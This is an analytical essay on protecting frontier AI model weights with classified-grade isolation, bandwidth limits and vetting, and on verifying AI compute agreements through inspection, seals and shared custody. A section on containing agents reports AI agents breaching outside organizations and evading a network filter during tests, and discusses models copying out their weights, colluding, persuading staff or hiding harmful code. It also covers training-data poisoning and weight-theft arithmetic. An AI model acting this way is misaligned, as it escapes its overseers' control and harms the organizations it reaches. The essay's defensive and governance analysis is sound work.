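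The authors call their vetting system the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances, but doubt it is enough against the attackers they have in mind. Companies may need the government's help, for example through classified contracts or a new law. The two-person rules are partly meant to compensate for weaker vetting, but they would be necessary even if every employee had a clearance, since Joshua Schulte and Edward Snowden both had clearances and still leaked classified material.

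Other experts also want the government involved. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from AI companies, government and elsewhere. Partnerships between government and AI companies came sixth in importance, and the paper's proposals for them include vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI. Several authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, but they seem to have little to gain from the vetting proposal.

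AI companies also generally can't buy the NSA's highest grade of encryptor or use the Trusted Foundry program unless they work with the government. The draft accepts commercial encryptors that meet a lower federal standard, but leaves open whether they are good enough.

Someone could plant text on the internet that makes a model behave badly after training on it, a problem that classified regions mostly don't have. The draft requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate area until software has screened it, with people reviewing some or all of what the software flags. The draft acknowledges that no current method reliably detects harmful data prepared by a skilled attacker.

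### How a slow exit protects the weights

The hardware limit on outgoing data is the draft's best idea, because it works even if nobody notices the thief. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the enclave's exit carries at most one megabit per second. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so copying it out would take eight million seconds, or about 93 days. The thief would need the exit's full capacity throughout, and the researchers would notice that their own results had stopped arriving. Using only a tenth of the capacity to avoid attention would take about two and a half years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

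The same exit has enough capacity for a lot of legitimate work. It can carry about 11 gigabytes a day, or roughly 1.8 billion words of plain text. That is enough to send each of a thousand researchers 1.8 million words a day, far more than they could read.

Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to choose its own limit on transfer speed. The right limit depends on the size of the weights file, which a thief may be able to shrink by storing each number less precisely, though this usually reduces the model's quality.

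| Exit speed | Full weights (1 terabyte) | Weights shrunk to a quarter | Source code (10 megabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 80 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 6 hours | Under 1 second |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | Under 1 second |

Limiting how fast data can leave a data center does almost nothing to protect source code or research ideas, which are small enough to transfer in seconds. An employee can also remember an idea and take it to another job. A state with enough chips might use stolen code or ideas to train a similar model. RAND has a separate framework for protecting such "algorithmic insights", with five security levels and 44 ways an attacker might obtain them.

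The draft also needs an exception for large transfers. Companies sometimes have to move a model to another site, and anything too big for the exit must travel on encrypted drives. A thief who stole one of these drives would avoid the speed limit, so nobody who carries a drive should also have the key that unlocks it. A second enclave with the same model would also help a thief, who could copy half of the weights from each and finish in 46 days.

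### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) covers a narrower job than the SL5 draft. Its proposed buildings would only run finished models (inference), not train models or host experiments. The weights go in once and never need to come out, so the designers can leave out most of the connections and software that make a research network hard to defend.

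RAND would divide the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes. Questions could then enter by one path and answers leave by another, and malware in the part that receives questions would have no direct way to send anything back. RAND would also formally verify the most important parts. The mathematical proofs this requires are practical only for fairly simple components, which is one reason RAND wants each part to have as few features as possible. A proof also can't show that the specification is right or that the factory built the chip as designed.

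RAND claims that companies can build these centers today with proven technology. In 2024 it wrote that SL5 was not yet possible, but it was referring to AI companies' systems in general, and the new claim covers only a restricted, single-purpose building. RAND still recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, which suggests the design has not been tested.

The authors concede that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the centers unsuitable for general use. They recommend the centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would be a serious drawback for a commercial service, whose engineers constantly change the programs that run a model to make it faster and cheaper. An emergency service might accept that drawback if it meant an enemy could not steal or alter the model.

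### What the US government has done

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The main public result so far is the draft by Guo and Tomlinson, which NIST published in July 2026 and opened for comment until September 25. It covers the "computing environment", meaning how people and data get in, how administrators manage the machines, and how the machines compute and store data.

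The draft leaves out most of what makes a classified region different: the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff. A company could therefore follow all of it without guarding its building or vetting its staff. NIST plans to cover these areas in related work. The draft does discuss supply-chain and insider threats in general terms, and it mentions that some high-security sites can limit the speed of outgoing data.

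NIST guidance is voluntary for private companies and does not automatically apply to national security systems. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that the government often writes NIST publications into its contracts, which could make the guidance binding on contractors. The supply chain may need separate rules. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, recommends that the Commerce Department map AI data centers' suppliers and discourage them from buying components from China.

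Congress has approached the problem through military purchasing. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it uses. The standards could apply to frontier developers that sell to the military, but a company without defense contracts would have no duty to comply. It is unclear how far the Pentagon has got in developing them.

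A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 may lead to the construction of high-security AI facilities. It gave officials 90 days to write a plan for computing resources that includes such facilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to set up partnerships with willing companies, which could include help with vetting staff and protecting data centers. Both kinds of help correspond to main gaps in the SL5 draft.

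Both deadlines passed by early October, and it is unclear what the agencies have completed. The facilities also depend on funding from Congress, according to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), agencies are supposed to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". This will conflict with isolating the models carefully unless the agencies start building the facilities soon.

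### Which uses of AI suit an isolated site

Training suits isolation fairly well because, although huge amounts of data have to enter, the weights can stay in the enclave and only progress reports need to leave. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) also gives a good reason to start with training sites, which concentrate weights, algorithms and training data in one place.

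The difficulty is the size of training runs, since developers increasingly train one model across several data centers. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links distant sites with dedicated fiber so that they can work together in near real time. The SL5 draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, though it speculates that some kinds of training might synchronize once a day using drives carried between sites. Ordinary training exchanges data far more often, so a developer that wants SL5 should probably plan for one very large campus.

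Internal research is a harder case. The text that researchers need can easily get through a slow exit, but they also study a model's internal workings, which can produce far more data than its answers do. They would have to analyze that data inside the enclave, using code that somebody had already checked. Researchers often respond to an unusual result by changing the code and looking again within minutes, and a signing process could make that take days.

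Thiergart and colleagues nevertheless consider research their main use case, because they expect AI models to do more of it. An AI model in an enclave could write an experiment, send it as text to the wider network and receive the results without its weights leaving the enclave. Isolation therefore becomes more practical as research becomes more automated. Automation would also make the weights more valuable to a thief, because the stolen model could do much of the work of a research staff.

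These measures best suit government use, because government customers already work on isolated networks, have clearances and accept slow updates. Google already offers its Gemini models at the Secret and Top Secret levels, and RAND's design could make such a service considerably safer than a normal classified region. But a thief needs only one copy of the weights, so if the developer also runs the same model in an ordinary commercial data center, a spy will target that one instead. The government's expensive data center will then protect its questions and the model's answers, but not the model itself.

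The classified cloud approach is least suited to a public service with millions of users, because the service has to connect to the internet. A company could still keep the weights in an enclave and let only text in and out through a low-bandwidth connection. But if 100 million people each received 1,000 words a day, the text would total about 600 gigabytes a day, and a connection fast enough to carry it could carry a terabyte of weights in about 40 hours. Compressing the text would allow a slower connection, but copying the weights out would still take days instead of months. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that limiting bandwidth works only if the weights are much larger than the output.

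Confidential computing could be more helpful for a service open to the public. Irregular, an AI security company, describes it as hardware that runs a model inside a protected area which the rest of the computer can't read. The hardware also produces a cryptographic proof of which program is running. A white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic discusses using it to protect both users' data and the model's weights. Confidential computing helps against a hacker who takes over the server, but it can't stop customers from sending the model many questions and training a cheaper imitation on the answers, a method known as distillation.

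The most practical arrangement may be for a developer to keep its strongest model in isolation for research and government work, and offer the public a weaker one. The developer would give up some revenue, and competitors might win customers by releasing their best models. This arrangement makes sense only if the isolated model is worth more inside the company than on sale. Thiergart and colleagues expect that to become true as AI does more of the research.

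### Speed, staff and chips

AI companies are most likely to object that isolation would slow them down. A one-gigawatt campus costs roughly $30 million a day in interest and falling chip value. If isolation wasted a tenth of its capacity, the loss would be about $1.1 billion a year, more than the low estimate for five years of extra construction, guards and staff. If only one company accepted this loss, it might fall behind a less careful rival.

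The task force proposes preparing now and isolating later, when a model is dangerous or valuable enough to justify it. This makes sense for buildings and chips, which take years to retrofit. It is riskier for working habits, because researchers who have never used signed code or a slow exit would have to learn during an emergency. A developer should therefore run at least one real project under these restrictions beforehand. Some loss of speed is also worth accepting, because a theft could erase the lead gained by moving faster.

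Too few people may have clearances, as well. A first Top Secret clearance takes eight months on average, and the task force wants companies to switch to SL5 in six. A company that vets people privately avoids the government's queue and can start years ahead. Few people could need the strictest checks if the company limits access to the enclaves and relaxes the draft's rule for offices. Still, whoever does the vetting, it would be hard to quickly find a few hundred engineers who understand both large AI clusters and classified-grade security.

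Clearance requirements for foreign-born researchers are a more sensitive problem. Naturalized citizens can get clearances, but permanent residents and visa holders ordinarily can't. A citizens-only rule would force a developer to exclude some of its best people, and some might take their knowledge to a competitor abroad. US law also generally prevents employers from rejecting permanent residents or refugees because they aren't citizens, unless a law or government contract requires it.

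Private vetting lets a company judge each person individually, and the draft does not generally require citizenship. It does not yet include a way to screen non-citizens to an equivalent standard. Hiring them raises a real security concern because a foreign government can threaten an employee's relatives at home. But citizens have relatives abroad too, and many of the best-known leakers were born in the United States. Limiting what any one person can do would protect against both coerced employees and leakers, whatever their citizenship, and would let companies keep more of their foreign researchers.

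AI chips are a weakness that vetting can't fix. According to Thiergart and colleagues, chipmakers' security promises don't cover an attacker who can physically open or probe the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also depend on the server's main processor for some of their protection, so an attacker who compromises that processor may get further. The draft calls for chips that control access to their own memory, encrypt traffic between one another and detect tampering.

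Some of these measures are becoming available. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's newer Rubin systems encrypt data across a whole rack. Encryption between chips helps against someone who taps a cable, but the chips still have to decrypt the weights to use them. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth in importance, which suggests that no adequate one exists yet.

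Until chips have stronger protections against physical attack, the data center's physical security has to compensate. An attacker has to reach a processor to probe it, and guards, searches and two-person integrity make that difficult even for employees. These measures work well while the chips stay in the building, but less well when a company sends failed chips back for repair or an attacker has altered a chip before delivery. Chipmakers need several years to add new security features, so developers who want them by 2028 or 2029 have to request them now.

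### Isolation as a way to contain AI agents

The same barriers could also help contain AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own and sometimes break out of the limits their developers set. The designers of classified regions did not have this threat in mind. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, Press Trust of India reported.

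In each case the agents had a route to outside systems. An air gap removes that route, so a mistake in a filter or a test's settings no longer lets an agent reach another company. Limiting how fast data can leave would also make it hard for a model to copy its own weights out. Thiergart and colleagues treat misbehaving models as a kind of insider, and Guo and Tomlinson treat agents the same way, but version 0.1 of the SL5 standard has no measures specifically for either.

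An air gap around the network doesn't control what agents do inside it. If nothing separated the agents, they could share information and work together against the company's systems. They might also persuade an employee to carry something outside, or hide harmful code in a program that a person later approves. A developer would therefore need barriers between agents as well as around them, and reviewers who don't rely on the model to check its own code.

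## Using the same measures to enforce rules on AI compute

In a classified region, the company, its guards and the accrediting official all want to protect the secrets, and the adversary is an outsider or a disloyal member of staff. With governed compute (AI chips whose use is subject to rules that someone other than their operator must be able to check or enforce), the adversary is an operator that wants to train a forbidden model and already controls access to the building. The host government may want the model too, and it controls the police, the security clearances and the visas that foreign inspectors need.

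*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, calls the party that has to show its compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. Under an agreement between states, the Prover can be a government that answers for the companies on its territory. The Verifier has to establish four things: that the declared computations happened as described, that they followed the rules, that known data centers did no other large-scale work, and that nobody is hiding a large data center. A violator needs to beat only the weakest of these checks. Walls and guards can help keep chips and monitoring equipment in place, but they don't show what the chips compute or whether a violation is happening in another building.

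For each measure used in a classified region, the table gives the people a rule-maker has to trust in three situations.

| Measure | Companies at home | Companies abroad | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | The builder, subject to government checks | The builder and the host government | The rival, which may have added hidden rooms |
| Guards | The company that pays them | The host government, whose law they obey | The rival |
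| Cleared staff | Employees willing to report their employer | Employees within reach of the host's police | The rival's own loyal citizens |
| Air gap | The company's account of what happens inside | The company and the host government | The rival, since the gap blocks remote checks |
| Inspection | The government's own inspectors | The host government, which can refuse entry | The rival, which chooses what inspectors see |

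### A government and the companies on its own soil

A government has the most power to enforce rules at home, where it can pass laws, enter buildings, question staff and prosecute offenders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American regimes that enforce security standards in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It outlines a similar regime for AI developers, with in-person inspections, government penetration tests, quarterly risk reports, protection for whistleblowers and a regulator that could suspend a company's operations.

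Mitch and colleagues focus on security standards, but a regulator could use the same powers to enforce limits on training. They rate this regime better than the voluntary alternatives on security and compliance, but worse on the burden it places on industry. They based these ratings on analogy, because nobody has yet tried such a regime on AI companies.

Accreditation of classified regions covers only companies that choose to sell to the government, and only the sites they use for that work. A developer that wanted to break a rule would do it at an unaccredited site. Domestic enforcement therefore needs a law that covers every large AI data center, including those with no government customers.

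Some features of a classified building would help a regulator. A hall with one main entrance, one loading bay and few other openings makes it easier to keep an accurate count of chips. The guards are less useful, since they work for the company and won't stop its chief executive from starting a training run. They could still report unusual deliveries to the regulator, which would cost little.

The government has some power over cleared employees because it can revoke their clearances. But vetting tests whether people will keep secrets, while a regulator needs people who will report their employer. Baker and colleagues argue that large projects are hard to hide because so many people work on them. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for its Gemini models. Strict compartments reduce the number of people who know enough to notice a violation, and AI will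 also reduce it as it does more of the research.

An air gap can prevent a company from renting its machines to a forbidden customer over the internet. It also prevents the regulator from monitoring the machines remotely, so someone has to visit or install a monitored one-way link for the logs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes one way to check the logs. The auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. Inspectors would later visit to look for tampering and compare what they find with the company's usage reports.

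A government can have legal powers and still fail to use them well. The Defense Department, for example, could have ended Microsoft's use of digital escorts years before it did. A regulator of AI companies would need staff who understand the machines well enough to question the documents that companies submit.

### American chips in the Gulf

The United States also wants to control how companies use American chips abroad, mainly to keep the chips from China. In 2024 the Commerce Department created a program that let foreign data centers apply to receive advanced chips without a license for each shipment. Applicants had to disclose their customers, access restrictions and cybersecurity, and agree to on-site inspections by US officials, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. The host government might also have to give assurances about secure use. These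 were the clearest public conditions on access and inspection in the recent export rules, but a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 abolished the program, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The conditions on individual licenses are mostly secret. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of chips equivalent to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The Commerce Department required them to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but people familiar with the deals would not specify the conditions, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had met "very strict conditions" to get its own approval. Outsiders can't tell whether those conditions include American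 guards, cleared operators or unannounced inspections.

The UAE's access has since become easier. A July 2026 rule lets eight American companies and UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same access until April 6, 2027. After that, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define what becoming one involves. Washington is therefore treating the host government as a trusted customer. This may be reasonable for an ally's army, but Washington can't use license conditions to enforce compute rules on a government that doesn't need a license.

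The November rule targets remote customers. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere will provide companies headquartered in China or certain other countries with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. If the data center refuses to provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule is a sensible way to catch a Chinese company that rents chips openly, but it is weaker against a front company or a host government that lends its own machines to an ally.

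Most classified-region measures are less effective in another country. A strong wall still stops thieves from taking chips, but the company must admit local police who have a lawful order, and foreign guards can't resist the host country's army. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that even close allies may have legal powers to compel companies to disclose data or alter operations. Embassies are protected by treaty against entry, but ordinary commercial data centers are not. Even that protection failed in 1979, when Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran and their government supported them.

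Employees are also more exposed to pressure from the host government. Its security service could arrest an American engineer who lives in Abu Dhabi or threaten to expel his family, and a local colleague would have even less protection. Rotating American staff through short postings and requiring approval from someone in the United States for sensitive commands would reduce this pressure. An air gap would interfere with that remote approval, and it would also prevent most Gulf sites from serving customers over a network, which is their commercial purpose.

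The United States has one strong form of leverage, because the Gulf's AI companies depend on American suppliers for new chips, spare parts and much of their software. A host government that seized a data center would lose access to the next generation of chips. That threat should deter a government that expects to keep buying for years, but it will be a weaker deterrent in a war or if China can supply good substitutes. It also depends on whether Washington is willing to punish a large customer. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that the ambiguity about G42's status will persist "as long as the US sees commercial interest without evidence of risk."

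A cooperative host can't guarantee a site's safety either. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. By September, Amazon had said it could not restore data held only in one of its UAE zones, according to EnterpriseAM. If a destroyed site held the only records of how its chips had been used, evidence of any violation would be lost too. Operators should therefore send usage logs to another country as they create them.

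### A room built to keep inspectors out

Between rivals, the purpose of a SCIF conflicts with that of verification, because a Chinese inspector in an American data center would be trying to learn some of what the building is designed to hide. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, because a state may have to show that it is complying by revealing things that make it less secure.

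Inspection and secrecy requirements conflict even before a data center opens. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, examines the designs of nuclear facilities and visits them during construction to look for hidden rooms and pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for AI data centers. But American rules require builders to protect drawings that identify a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a secure space for handling classified intelligence.

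Shielding conceals some of the evidence a verifier wants. Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals can help show whether chips are doing the work their owner declared. Sensors inside the shielding would let the verifier collect this evidence, but the host would have to let a foreign device into the room and trust that it measures only what both sides agreed to.

Lawfare contrasts human inspectors, who can't forget what they see, with computer code, which both sides can examine and which can be limited to reporting an agreed result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this kind of shared testing. But they were willing partners, and rival states would also need to trust the chips that run the code.

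Governments can avoid some of this conflict. Harack and colleagues advise them to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can visit later without learning unrelated secrets. Putting frontier AI in a classified region could instead place an agency's intelligence reports and its most powerful AI models in the same hall, which would give the agency a genuine reason to refuse entry. If the United States expects to negotiate limits on AI, it should build AI campuses with protection like a SCIF's, but in separate buildings that hold no government secrets.

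### Inspectors, entrances and shared custody

Arms-control agreements have often had to cover buildings whose contents are secret. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived near a missile factory in Votkinsk in the Soviet Union, and Soviet inspectors lived near one in Utah. They could examine vehicles and containers leaving the site that were large enough to hold a banned missile, but they had no general right to walk around inside the factory.

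*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes similar monitoring for data centers, with both sides watching everything that goes in or out. It rates this as highly feasible within two years and expects existing fences and cameras to be enough if inspectors share control of them. A SCIF suits this monitoring well because it has few openings. But chips are much harder to spot than missiles. Brookings notes that individual Nvidia H100s are small enough to smuggle, so inspectors would have to search parcels and people. They would also have to check every delivery of replacement parts, which a large site needs daily.

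*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that would sit on the link between a data center's clusters and the outside world and record traffic for later checks. Both sides would have to trust the device. It would be convenient to install at a site that already limits outgoing data to protect its model weights. However, a training run can continue for months with little traffic across that link, so the records would provide only partial evidence of the work inside.

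Inspectors stationed at a data center can do more than monitor who enters. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspectors who stay on site continuously to catch tampering, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) has them count chips and audit security. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites American slaughterhouses, which can't operate unless a government inspector is present. If no other method gives enough assurance, the draft requires owners to switch off their chips while inspectors or approved devices confirm that they stay off. Verifying that chips are off is much easier than verifying that they are used only as permitted, because switched-off chips draw no power and process no secrets that an inspector could see.

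The draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to more sensitive facilities and relies more on technical checks there. A treaty would be hard to get without this concession. But a government would most likely put a forbidden project in one of these facilities, and the technical checks are the least mature part of the system.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a compromise called managed access. The inspected country may cover equipment, remove papers and restrict inspectors' routes, provided it makes a reasonable effort to show its compliance in other ways. It may also log off its computers. That works at a chemical plant, where the computers are usually incidental, but in a data center they are what the inspectors came to check. Managed access could protect cable layouts, customers' names and neighboring rooms while inspectors count the racks, but it can't show whether those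 racks trained a banned model.

Shared custody comes closer to answering that question. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that rival states would build, inspect and guard together. The check would go roughly as follows:

1. While a company's own chips work, trusted hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes what the data was without revealing it.
2. The company later brings the actual model, code and data to the neutral site.
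3. Computers there confirm that this material matches the commitment, then test whether it followed the rules.
4. Only the result leaves.

Baker and colleagues describe how the two states could divide the work of guarding such a cluster. To protect its secrets, the inspected state controls an outer room, where it blocks radio signals and searches everyone who leaves. The checking state supplies and secures the computers inside, so that nobody can falsify the tests. Of all the proposals, this one makes the best use of a classified region's techniques. Shielding, exit searches and a slow data connection all help because each side uses them against the danger that worries it.

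A neutral site needs far fewer chips than the data centers it checks because it can repeat a random sample of their work. But the check depends on the commitments being complete. If a state used some of its chips without the trusted hardware detecting it, the state could bring accurate records of its other work to the neutral site and leave out the undetected work. Harack and colleagues therefore assume inspection and continuous monitoring at the ordinary data centers too.

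Experts' assessments of readiness differ partly because they address different questions. Inspectors can count chips now, but proving that a determined state isn't fooling them is much harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls physical inspection "currently deployable", but adds that it is labor-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites earlier work that found the highest level of assurance, meant to detect active deception, is not yet feasible. Harack and colleagues think rules on computation in data centers can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort, though this is an informed guess about research that governments have barely funded.

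### Sealing a box instead of guarding a building

Another approach is to protect a small enclosure around the chips and let the host guard the building as it likes. The IAEA already uses tamper-evident seals on containers of nuclear material. A seal has to make it obvious to a returning inspector that someone opened the container, but it doesn't have to stop them from opening it.

More ambitious enclosures would react to tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one that creates an encryption key from physical measurements of the enclosure. If someone drills into it, the measurements change and the correct key can't be recreated, so the data inside stays encrypted. This works even with the power off, when an ordinary alarm might not.

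Sealing the hardware reduces the number of people the verifier has to trust. A dishonest guard can let an intruder into the hall, but the intruder still has to open the sealed hardware. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposes combining evidence from components with tamper-evident cameras and access logs, and letting outside parties check the combined evidence. This would also help ordinary security, since a cloud company could show customers that nobody had opened their servers.

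Maintenance is an obstacle because each repair inside a sealed box would break the seal. An inspector could attend the repair, or the company could leave failed servers switched off and replace them in batches. Batching wastes expensive chips but gives a corrupt technician fewer chances to tamper.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that engineers could adapt existing methods into a "best-effort" tamper-evident enclosure with two to ten person-years of work, and that it could be ready for use within one to three years. The paper treats defense against a state that attacks openly as a separate project, which would depend on whether promising methods emerge. The distinction matters because a host government can spend months on an attack that a dishonest employee would have to finish overnight.

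Chips also have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware protections of leading companies. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after production. At $30,000 each, replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Separate monitoring devices are easier to replace and can use simpler, older chips that both sides can examine, so they are a better first investment.

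### Six months alone with a sealed cluster

Suppose an American company operates 1,000 AI chips in a country that isn't an ally. The chips sit in 125 sealed servers, each with an encrypted copy of a valuable model. The host country has agreed that the chips will run only approved models for civilian customers. Inspectors visit every month, and the chips stop working unless they receive a new digital license every two weeks. Then relations collapse, and the host expels the inspectors and keeps the cluster for six months.

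The company learns of the breach immediately and stops issuing licenses, so the chips should shut down within two weeks. Until then, the host may try to read the decrypted model from running servers. After that, it has to defeat an enclosure or the licensing system.

The host can learn by trial and error, even if it ruins some servers. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, independent of the others. A thief who tries two servers in a weekend has about a 10% chance of opening at least one. A host that tries 25 over two months has about a 72% chance. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because engineers learn from failures, and a sound enough design might defeat them all. But a seal that works well against a thief can easily fail against a government with a laboratory and spare servers.

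One success is enough to steal the model. If the same method also unlocks the remaining 100 servers, the host has 800 working chips for the other four months. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each and 40% efficiency, the chips could perform about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a sixth of the 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> that Belfield gives for GPT-4's training. That wouldn't produce a frontier model in 2026, though the host could keep using the chips after the six months ended. A seized cluster of 100,000 chips would be a much more serious loss.

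When the inspectors return, they will learn what happened from the broken seals. The risk of leaving such evidence would deter a government that hoped to cheat secretly and keep buying chips, but not one that had already decided to break the agreement. Even if all the seals look intact, the inspectors shouldn't trust the hardware, because six months might be enough to forge a seal or alter firmware without leaving a trace. The agreement should treat a long absence of inspectors as a breach in itself and require the replacement of every server.

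The company can limit the damage in advance by keeping its best models out of the country, making each cluster small enough that it could bear the loss, and setting the servers to erase their keys as soon as inspectors lose access. But automatic erasure would make a false alarm disruptive, and the host might object that a foreign company could shut down services its hospitals use. A host that depends on the cluster will want some say over when the keys are erased, which brings back the problem of whom to trust.

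### Custody and the concentration of power

Even a trustworthy system of guards and seals gives power to whoever runs it. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could centralize information and power. Classified-style custody increases that danger, because a government that guards the machines, vets the staff and approves the models could use the machines and models to watch or suppress its opponents. Secrecy that keeps out foreign spies would also keep out journalists and most legislators. An employee who objected could lose the clearance the job requires, or face prosecution for telling the public.

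One answer is to narrow what the government controls. Baker and colleagues would verify only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, to exclude ordinary computers. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, such as disabling chips remotely. In a weaker version, the verifier could see each license but not refuse it. This would preserve evidence of violations and remove the power to switch off a rival's chips, but it would not stop a violation in progress.

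Another is to build checks into a government project itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards in case the US government takes over the development of AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work, but does not argue that it should. They include a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to reject major decisions, and contingency plans in case insiders try to seize power. Staff could also raise objections anonymously through a representative.

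These checks would help, but a president who wanted to misuse the project could weaken them. For example, Hegseth halved the Pentagon's independent testing office even though the law requires the office to exist. An oversight board would need its own budget, members whom the president couldn't easily dismiss, and technical staff with direct access to the machines. It would also need the authority to report abuses to Congress without approval from the project's leaders.

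Belfield argues for spreading control among countries. A joint project between the United States and its allies could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a single state or by large technology companies. Allies would have a check on misuse if they held some of the keys needed to run the system. If all the chips and guards were in the United States, allies could complain about misuse but not prevent it. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

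Leaving frontier AI with private companies also concentrates power, because very few can afford it. Their executives don't face elections, and a company can hide misuse behind trade secrecy. These are better reasons for government supervision than for government custody. A regulator can inspect a data center and suspend its operations without owning the models or commanding the staff. In the United States, companies could keep running the machines, while a regulator checked them and a separate body held the logs and the power to approve a shutdown. A president could still pressure all three, but would have to involve more people, some of whom might refuse or tell others.
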